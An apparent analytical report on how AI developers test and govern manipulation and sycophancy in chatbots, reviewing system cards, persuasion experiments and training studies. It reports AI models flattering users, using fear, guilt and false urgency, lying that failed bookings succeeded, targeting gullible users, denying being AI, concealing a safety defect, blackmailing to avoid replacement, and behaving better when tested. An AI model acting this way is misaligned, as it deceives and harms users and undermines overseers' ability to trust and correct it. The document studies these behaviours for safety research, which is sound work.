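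xAI had already begun testing for it. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported results from MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised. One model tries to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses the word or doesn't say it within 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a version of the older Grok 3 Mini, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at such a simple test. The result is some evidence of low skill, but the opponent was software, and tricking it into saying a word is a long way from changing what a person believes.

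The same system card has much better evidence on how Grok treats its users in its chapter on loss of control, where xAI classes deception and sycophancy as tendencies of the model. In one test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for Grok 4. In another, xAI gave Grok pairs of conversations in which the users held opposite beliefs, for instance about whether aliens exist. Its replies differed substantially in 35 per cent of the pairs, almost the same as before. Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions in 2 per cent of simulated conversations, down from 8 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI also lowers the model's reward during training when another language model flags these behaviours.

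This is closer to what a user needs than a codeword game, and it shows that a developer can treat influence as a tendency of the model and still class "manipulation" as misuse. But the limits are weak. The December 2025 framework allowed xAI to release a model if it was dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. Grok 4 would have passed with 43 per cent, and Grok 4.20 scored 27 per cent. xAI set no limit for sycophancy.

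In that framework, xAI also disclosed that it uses the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead the user. This is a rule for the model's conduct, though it covers only deception. The passages on loss of control in the June 2026 version contain neither this statement nor the one-in-two limit.

xAI also found that when a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of cases, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model getting better at following system prompts. A business that builds on Grok and wants its chatbot to guilt-trip customers might therefore find the newer model more likely to comply.

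### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as a category of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other means, including its usage policies and the Model Spec.

After this change, OpenAI no longer had a threshold for persuasion at which it promised extra safeguards or a delay. But the two documents it pointed to cover both the user's conduct and the model's. Google has nearly the reverse arrangement, with a threshold and elaborate tests but little published on how Gemini may influence people.

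Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation, whether by a person or by the model. Meta has also published no conduct rule on manipulation.

### Does large-scale manipulation need an organiser?

Classing manipulation as misuse makes most sense for the harms these frameworks are meant to prevent. To swing an election or recruit for a terrorist group, somebody has to choose the target, the message and the moment. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) warns that cheap and persuasive models could let political actors reach hundreds of thousands of people with individually tailored messages. By contrast, a chatbot that manipulates users without anyone directing it might encourage one user to buy shares and another to sell them, and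 the effects would partly cancel out.

Google has particular reason to worry about misuse. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion without a jailbreak, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation. The misuse chapter is the right place to start if the aim is to stop a propagandist.

The other argument is that a model's capabilities are easier to measure than its tendencies. Tendencies vary with the wording of the prompt and the length of the conversation, and a model may behave better when it detects a test, as xAI acknowledges. To measure capability, Google can instruct a model to manipulate people as effectively as it can and see how much it influences them. If the model barely changes anyone's mind even when given a list of manipulative tactics and told to use them, it seems unlikely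 to manipulate people more effectively unprompted. Testing for misuse would then cover the unprompted case as well.

This is a strong argument, but it depends on the test being the worst case. Google's participants talked to a chatbot about an assigned topic in a study. A lonely subscriber may talk to a companion chatbot every night for a year and tell it things that no study participant would. A model that is only modestly persuasive in one sitting could have much more influence over that year, without anyone instructing it to.

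The argument that scale requires an organiser has a similar gap. Training can partly replace an organiser, because every copy of a model has learned the same habits. If people's ratings taught a chatbot to praise risky decisions, it would push many users in the same direction, and the effects wouldn't cancel out. Such harm might still fall short of what Google calls severe, but it would be the sort of lesser but significant harm for which Google created tracked levels in other areas.

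Moving manipulation into the misalignment chapter wouldn't be enough to fix this. In simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model does something harmful because a user asked, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker. The retired teacher's adviser was neither granting a harmful request nor working against her instructions. A framework would cover her case only if it limited how often a model uses manipulative tactics on people who haven't asked for them. Google already collects most of the data it would need for such a limit in its propensity tests.

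## Evidence that models influence users without being told to manipulate

A missing conduct rule would matter little if models manipulated people only when told to. Google has tested whether Gemini 3 Pro does so without being told. Akbulut and colleagues published the full results of these experiments, which involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in March 2026.

### Nine experiments with a hidden goal

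The researchers ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had given it a side to argue for.

The researchers gave Gemini the hidden goal in both versions of its instructions. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

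Participants then marked their view again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate to a campaign group, as in the smaller study in Google's safety report. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could give up bonus money for a trial. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

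To measure how often Gemini tried to manipulate people, the researchers had another language model check its replies in the policy experiments for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", which means setting up another group as bad or blaming it unfairly
- doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
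- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini's replies contained at least one cue 30.3 per cent of the time when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent of the time when it had only the hidden goal. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common cues in both versions.

The effect on people followed a different pattern. In the table, "changed sides" covers participants who began on the opposite side from the cards or Gemini. "Strengthened" covers those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages come from Akbulut and colleagues' published participant counts.

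| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

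On policy, both versions of Gemini influenced people more than the cards did, and the small differences between the two versions were not statistically significant. When Gemini was told to manipulate, its rate of manipulative replies more than tripled, but it did not clearly change more minds. The instruction did have a significant effect on two of the other results. In finance it strengthened more people's existing preference, and in health it led more people to change sides.

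On health, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also unusually effective on health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

Some cues may have backfired. People changed their views less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned others or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it.

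### How close this comes to unprompted behaviour

Gemini had a side to argue for and hid it, so the 8.8 per cent figure does not show a chatbot manipulating people entirely unprompted. But the test resembles a common commercial situation, in which a business tells its chatbot to sell a fund and lets the model choose how. The business hasn't asked for manipulation, so it may not have broken a use rule against it, yet about one reply in eleven might contain a manipulative cue. The rate could be higher for a real business, because its prompt might not include the researchers' instruction against deception.

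Google's simulated conversations come closer to unprompted behaviour. In the set where Gemini only had to help the simulated user decide, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a cue. If cues were spread evenly, about 9 per cent of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. The figure for human users may be lower, since Gemini used cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones in the other two conditions. Some of the cues may also have been justified. Cues that cast doubt on the user's surroundings were relatively more common in this set, and a chatbot helps the user when it questions an unreliable news story.

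All of these percentages depend on the language model that did the counting. It got about 95 per cent of clear examples right, but only 57 per cent of a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between 8.8 and 30.3 per cent is probably real, but a rate as low as 1.9 per cent could easily be mostly mistakes.

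The list of cues also leaves out flattery and sycophancy, which El-Sayed and colleagues included among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion. If Gemini had told the retired teacher that she had a rare instinct for business, that reply would not have added to the count of cues. The experiments did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, where people may be most exposed. King, who announced the results for Google DeepMind, cautioned that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

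### Persuasion by facts

If manipulative cues had little effect on policy views, ordinary argument is the most likely reason Gemini was more persuasive than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't distinguish people who gave in to pressure from people who were convinced by a good reason.

Other experiments they review support this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or tailoring to the individual. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on tailoring is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, but Hackenburg and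 colleagues found only small effects.

A chatbot that changes someone's mind with relevant facts is persuading them rationally, and a developer has no reason to forbid that in general. What Gemini did in the experiments is harder to classify, because it picked its arguments to serve a goal it concealed. Participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the version that had only a hidden goal 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective after discussing policy with it. Gemini's behavior could be manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's hidden-influence account, even if every fact was true.

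A conduct rule that listed only tactics such as guilt and false urgency would therefore miss some of the influence in these experiments. OpenAI's default of objectivity would cover it, as would Anthropic's test of whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Google's guidance that Gemini shouldn't convey an opinion unless the user asks for one would also cover the policy conversations.

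Participants also rated the two versions almost equally for helpfulness on policy, at 4.25 and 4.24 out of 5, although one used manipulative cues far more often. A developer could not have detected that difference from these ratings, and developers use people's ratings to train their models.

### How training can reward flattery and pressure

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works roughly like this:

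1. The model writes two or more answers to the same message.
2. A person picks the answer they prefer. The developer may also record what real users do, such as clicking a thumbs-up or sending another message.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, then repeats the process.

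Training on people's preferences can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. In the most common type of reward model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is each answer's score. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but A includes praise, and people choose A 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will then learn to score A about 0.41 higher than B.

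Training can turn that mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually include a penalty, of strength β, to keep the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour. If training reached its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of the chatbot giving A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a chatbot that had been equally likely to give either answer would give the flattering one 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum and involves many other considerations, but it pushes the chatbot in the same direction.

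Pressure can arise in a similar way if the developer rewards engagement. Suppose users who say goodnight tend to reply again when the chatbot sounds hurt. If the developer counts each further message as a success, training will favour sounding hurt, because the score goes up regardless of why the user stayed.

Researchers have known for some time that models can become more sycophantic after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and notes that it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. In the paper's account, people's comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then makes the model more sycophantic.

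### Experiments on the training itself

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by things like drugs or theft, who rated it higher when it encouraged them. In another, it tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. At first, the chatbot behaved well almost all the time in both settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through.

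In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent. It gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. A developer that checked only average behaviour could easily miss the problem and release the model.

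Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely helped in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Discouraging lies left room for subtler influence, much as a rule that covers only deception would.

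The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2 per cent result requires only a small minority of real people to give such ratings, which seems plausible. They also point out that paid raters are a safer source of feedback than users. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn tricks that work on people in general but can't target an individual's weaknesses.

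Later work found a similar effect when models competed for an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, and nine of the ten measurements rose, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. One model, for example, misrepresented products in 0.9 per cent of its pitches before training and 1.4 per cent after. Only disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell.

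Many of these increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The training worked on real people, who preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. However, the models were writing advertisements and posts rather than holding conversations.

### Training for engagement at Meta

Meta has described using this kind of training on the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The stated goal was to increase engagement. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained reward models on the rankings. It then tested each new version of the chat models on randomly chosen users for a week.

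Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight versions Meta released increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much active users engaged.

Meta's engineers found that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up would learn to flatter. They compared this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, and decided not to use such signals as a direct reward. They still used predictions of whether a user would click thumbs-up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes, to help choose training examples.

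Meta ran safety checks and tracked many features of the replies, including length, emojis, preachiness and unnecessary refusals. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list do not include flattery, emotional pressure or dependence.

None of this proves that the characters manipulated anyone. People may have stayed because the conversations had improved or because the characters could now make pictures, which also raised engagement. But the engagement figures don't show whether users stayed for fun or because leaving felt unkind. A published rule on how the model may keep people talking would be especially useful for a product trained this way, but Meta has none.

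### Flattery in released models

The evidence of unprompted influence is strongest for sycophancy, because researchers can ask released models ordinary questions and compare their answers with people's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human respondents did.

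In one test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. They also approved of 47 per cent of the actions in a separate set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as lying about having sent documents. Reddit users are an imperfect moral standard, but the second result suggests that the models weren't just more lenient than a harsh forum.

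The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US to test whether such answers affect judgement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and another not to be sycophantic.

People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Participants stated their intentions straight after a conversation, so the results don't show how many actually failed to apologize.

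Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, and that it was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Flattery can thus weaken someone's reasoning without a false statement, by leaving out what they would need to consider. These higher ratings from real people also supply the missing step in the training mechanism, because a developer who trained on them would reward the answers that harmed users' judgement.

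A friendlier tone made no significant difference to these effects on judgement, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI instead of a person. Several use policies require people to disclose when a text or chatbot is artificial. Disclosure may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it did not protect participants against flattery in this experiment.

### Do developers without conduct rules have worse models?

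*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions. To compare developers, it puts the same 660 prompts, in six categories, to 14 models from five companies. Three language models judge the replies.

DarkBench's categories are favouring the developer's own products, building a false friendship to retain the user, sycophancy, pretending to be human, changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it ("sneaking"), and producing harmful content. Dark patterns appeared in 48 per cent of conversations. The researchers designed the prompts to draw out the behaviour, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in everyday use. Sycophancy appeared in only 13 per cent, but this isn't directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' result, because DarkBench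 counts dishonest support for a user's beliefs and they counted approval of the user's actions.

The table gives the range across each company's models. The second column averages the five categories other than harmful content, because that category mostly concerns what users can get a model to produce, which is a matter for use rules.

| Developer | All six categories | Without harmful content | False friendship | Sycophancy |
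|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (4 models) | 30–36% | 30–38% | 41–84% | 1–4% |
| Google (3) | 48–56% | 50–57% | 78–91% | 7–16% |
| OpenAI (4) | 48–61% | 44–56% | 65–95% | 9–26% |
| Mistral (2) | 56–59% | 50–53% | 65–93% | 23–32% |
| Meta (1) | 61% | 59% | 97% | 24% |

Anthropic's models did best and Meta's did worst, as one would expect if conduct rules helped. OpenAI's results don't fit this pattern because they were close to Google's and Mistral's. But three of the four OpenAI models tested came out before the company published its first Model Spec in May 2024, so they provide little evidence about the document's effect.

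Kran and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect each company's values and attitude to safety. That is possible, but the companies also differ in their training data, their methods and the size of the models tested. A company that cares about manipulation might both publish a rule and train its models more carefully, in which case the rule itself could have had no effect. Meta's position is based on a single model. The judges weren't entirely neutral either, because the one from Google was more lenient than the others about Gemini's bias towards Google's products.

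The test also left out the system prompts that companies use in their own apps, so the Gemini app or Meta AI might behave better or worse than the models did in the test. All the models tested are now old. Google has since released newer generations of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, which it used in its own experiments, and Meta has introduced the Muse family.

*The Siren Song of LLMs*, a later study by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), examines how users perceive and respond to dark patterns, grouped by whether a chatbot's output shapes beliefs, prolongs use or steers decisions. Google's experiments with Gemini measured beliefs and decisions but not prolonged use, which Meta trained its characters to achieve.

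The evidence is thinnest for xAI. Neither DarkBench nor Cheng and colleagues tested Grok, and xAI's own sycophancy tests used different questions, so their results aren't comparable with those in the table. The available data therefore can't show whether developers without conduct rules have more manipulative models, but they do show flattery in models from companies both with and without such rules.

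## Whether a written rule changes what a model does

Developers that publish conduct rules have also released models that flatter people, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A developer's lack of such rules matters mainly if rules affect how models behave. Experiments on training suggest that they do, but the effect depends on how the developer uses the rules, and a developer can get much of it without publishing them.

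### How a behaviour document enters training

Developers use behaviour documents to produce training examples, to grade a model's answers during training, and to test the finished model.

Anthropic has Claude produce much of the training material from the constitution: conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process. Claude takes a section of the constitution, invents a user with a difficult ethical problem, and drafts an answer. It then rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the rewriting. Models trained on the rewritten answers took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in about 1 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 19 per cent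 when the researchers skipped this step.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on how well they follow the Model Spec, and also on correctness, safety and whether users like them. A rule against flattery may therefore compete with a reward for pleasing users.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that OpenAI uses to check whether its models follow individual clauses of the Model Spec. Another OpenAI model grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because OpenAI judged the older models against rules it had revised since training them. The conversations are also simple and everyday, so the scores don't show how the models behave under pressure.

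### Experiments that change the document

A company improves many things between one model and the next, so comparing its old and new models can't isolate the effect of a document. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying the document and keeping the later training the same.

Researchers wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same preferences in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on texts discussing the first specification and another copy on texts discussing the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions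 on political questions, a difference that only the documents could explain.

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking data. Training on texts about a self-preservation specification, then on examples of good behaviour, reduced harmful actions from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. Training only on examples that included the model's reasoning reduced them to 14 and 48 per cent. In the first model, the gap between the two methods disappeared with enough examples.

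Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65 to 19 per cent. Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but both are attempts to control what a person does. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect of a rule against flattery would survive training that rewards flattery.

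How a rule is written also matters. Li and colleagues found that models trained on five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. One model did this 20 per cent of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced the figure to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons for the original rules reduced it to 2 per cent. A developer might therefore prevent more manipulation by explaining why it is wrong than by adding to a list of forbidden tactics.

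None of these methods requires the developer to publish the document, and Anthropic had not yet done so when it trained Claude Opus 4.5.

### An audit against two constitutions

The broadest outside test of whether models follow these documents is a 2026 audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* The researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each statement, a language model using an auditing program called Petri invented a situation and pressured the model being tested for up to 30 turns. Language models then scored the conversations and checked the suspicious ones against the document.

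The table shows the share of conversations with a confirmed violation. A dash means the researchers did not report a result for that combination.

| Model | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 11.7% |
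| GPT-5 | – | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Both companies' models improved a lot, but not only because of the companies' documents. Claude's violation rate had already halved by Sonnet 4.5, which came before Anthropic began its special training on the long constitution. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from training on the documents, how much from better training in general, and how much from models recognising that they were being tested.

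The best sign that the documents matter is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each did better on its own developer's document. GPT-5.2 broke Anthropic's rules about four times as often as OpenAI's, whereas a model that was simply well behaved should have done well on both. This isn't conclusive, because part of the match may come from OpenAI writing down what its models already did. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "in many ways" descriptive.

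### What Gemini's score shows

Google has published no behaviour document, yet Gemini 3 Pro followed OpenAI's Model Spec almost as well as OpenAI's own models did. Gemini had 12 violations in 196 conversations, and GPT-5.2 had 7 in 197 at its medium reasoning setting, a difference small enough to be chance. At the low setting, GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini, with 14 violations.

The Model Spec may still affect what a model does. Much of it asks for things that any developer would want, such as following instructions and refusing to help with serious crimes, and a model can learn these without the document. For example, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model that had not been shown a particular constitution still chose the answer that constitution called for on 94.2 per cent of 240 test questions. Showing it the constitution raised the score only to 98.3 per cent. Picking the right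 answer in a test is also easier than behaving well when a user or deployer pushes for something else.

A written rule can change a model's behavior more when the model doesn't already follow it. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models four constitutions and tested them on medical ethics. The constitutions changed the models' scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice, but hardly affected their scores for doing good, which were already high. The same pattern could explain why Gemini did so much worse on Anthropic's constitution, which has more unusual requirements. Flattery is probably another area with room for improvement, because training on people's ratings can reward it.

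Gemini is also an imperfect example of a model without rules, because Google has output guidelines for the Gemini app. *SpecEval*, a separate project that audits models against their developers' guidelines, counts Google among the companies that publish detailed specifications. The audit therefore compares different kinds of documentation and training, and can't show what Gemini would do if Google had written no guidelines.

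Anthropic tries to separate the constitution's effect from general good behaviour in its own tests. *Constitutional Adherence*, a web page summarizing the method, explains that a language model investigates 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to differ from what a generally well-behaved model would do. It creates situations where the model being tested must choose between following the constitution and acting as a generally well-behaved model would, then scores the result from −3 to +3. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. Running the same test on Gemini would give a better comparison than the overall violation rates.

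### Violations that involved manipulation

The audit's overall rates cover everything from weapons to unnecessary refusals, so they don't measure manipulation. Some of the individual conversations are more informative.

In one case, a user was hesitating over a medical appointment, and the model used false urgency to press them to decide at once. It later admitted that it had chosen language to make the user feel bad about hesitating. The appointment may well have been a good idea, but Anthropic's constitution rules out such pressure even when it is for the user's benefit.

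Several other violations began with a deployer's instructions. GPT-5.1 followed a system prompt instruction to present scepticism about democratic participation as a fringe view. When the user objected, the model replied that it couldn't turn the instruction off, although deployers cannot override the rule against political manipulation under the Model Spec. Gemini 3 Pro concealed a thermostat's safety defect from a customer who had mentioned a fire risk and a baby.

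Claude's most persistent problem was claiming to be human. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 played a customer service worker at a financial company and denied being an AI five times. The constitution forbids this when someone sincerely wants to know, but it also requires Claude to follow deployers' instructions in most cases. Every Claude model in the audit sometimes gave the second rule too much weight and broke the first, even though the first was clear.

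These results probably understate, in some respects, how often the models break their rules. A second method, which searches for single messages that make a model fail, found many violations that Petri had missed. Among Claude models, most of these were invented facts and figures. But Petri's situations put much more pressure on a model than most users do, so a rate of 2.0 per cent doesn't mean that Claude breaks a rule in one in fifty ordinary conversations. Claude models also acted as auditors for both documents, which may have favoured Claude.

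### Rules that conflict or leave too much open

A model can't reliably follow an unclear rule. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear rules by generating more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. For example, they asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

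The researchers gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 cases. In more than 70,000 cases, some models favoured the value and others opposed it.

Companies may want different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that anyone's rules are bad. A more useful test compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often in cases where models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found many contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. For instance, the Spec told models to assume that users had good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. These rules conflict when a user requests risky information that has a possible research use.

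The three language models that graded answers for compliance with the Model Spec disagreed about what its rules meant. Their agreement was only moderate (0.42, where 1 is perfect). In one case, they differed over whether a model could object to an editing request that seemed bad for the user or should simply make the edits.

Rules on manipulation are likely to have this problem more than most, because philosophers and developers don't agree on what counts as manipulation. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations like the fitness coach's, which mix good evidence with shaming. If one grader penalizes the coach for manipulation and another rewards it for motivating the client, the model gets inconsistent feedback.

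Zhang and colleagues also found that some models tried to influence voters towards particular candidates, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok emphasized "emotional depth and authentic connection" more often than other models. A rule about dependence would be useful for traits like emotional depth, even though emotional depth isn't manipulation. The researchers caution that the differences between models could have causes other than unclear rules. They relied mainly on Claude models as judges and took their list of values from Claude's conversations.

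### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy when it released an especially sycophantic model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that its Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI linked to in its first statement was dated 11 April, two weeks before the update.

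OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy under control. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also did not test specifically for compliance with its rule against sycophancy before launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress. As with Google's safety framework, the strongest checks were for misuse, and the model's treatment of its users got less attention. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

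By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a temporary fix and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The rule didn't prevent the release, and it probably wasn't the main reason OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI was responding to users' reactions and its own monitoring, and the press had taken an interest. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the episode "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists. A company without a written rule might well have withdrawn an update that irritated its customers so much.

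The rule made more difference afterwards, because OpenAI could hardly defend the flattery as a friendlier personality when its own Model Spec treated sycophancy as a fault. OpenAI says one purpose of publishing the Model Spec is to help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Outsiders can't tell this about flattery from Meta's AI characters, because Meta hasn't published how much flattery it considers too much.

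OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with personality or deception as reasons to block a launch, and better measure whether its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe published their tests eleven months later. So the rule affected how OpenAI checks its models, but only after a public failure.

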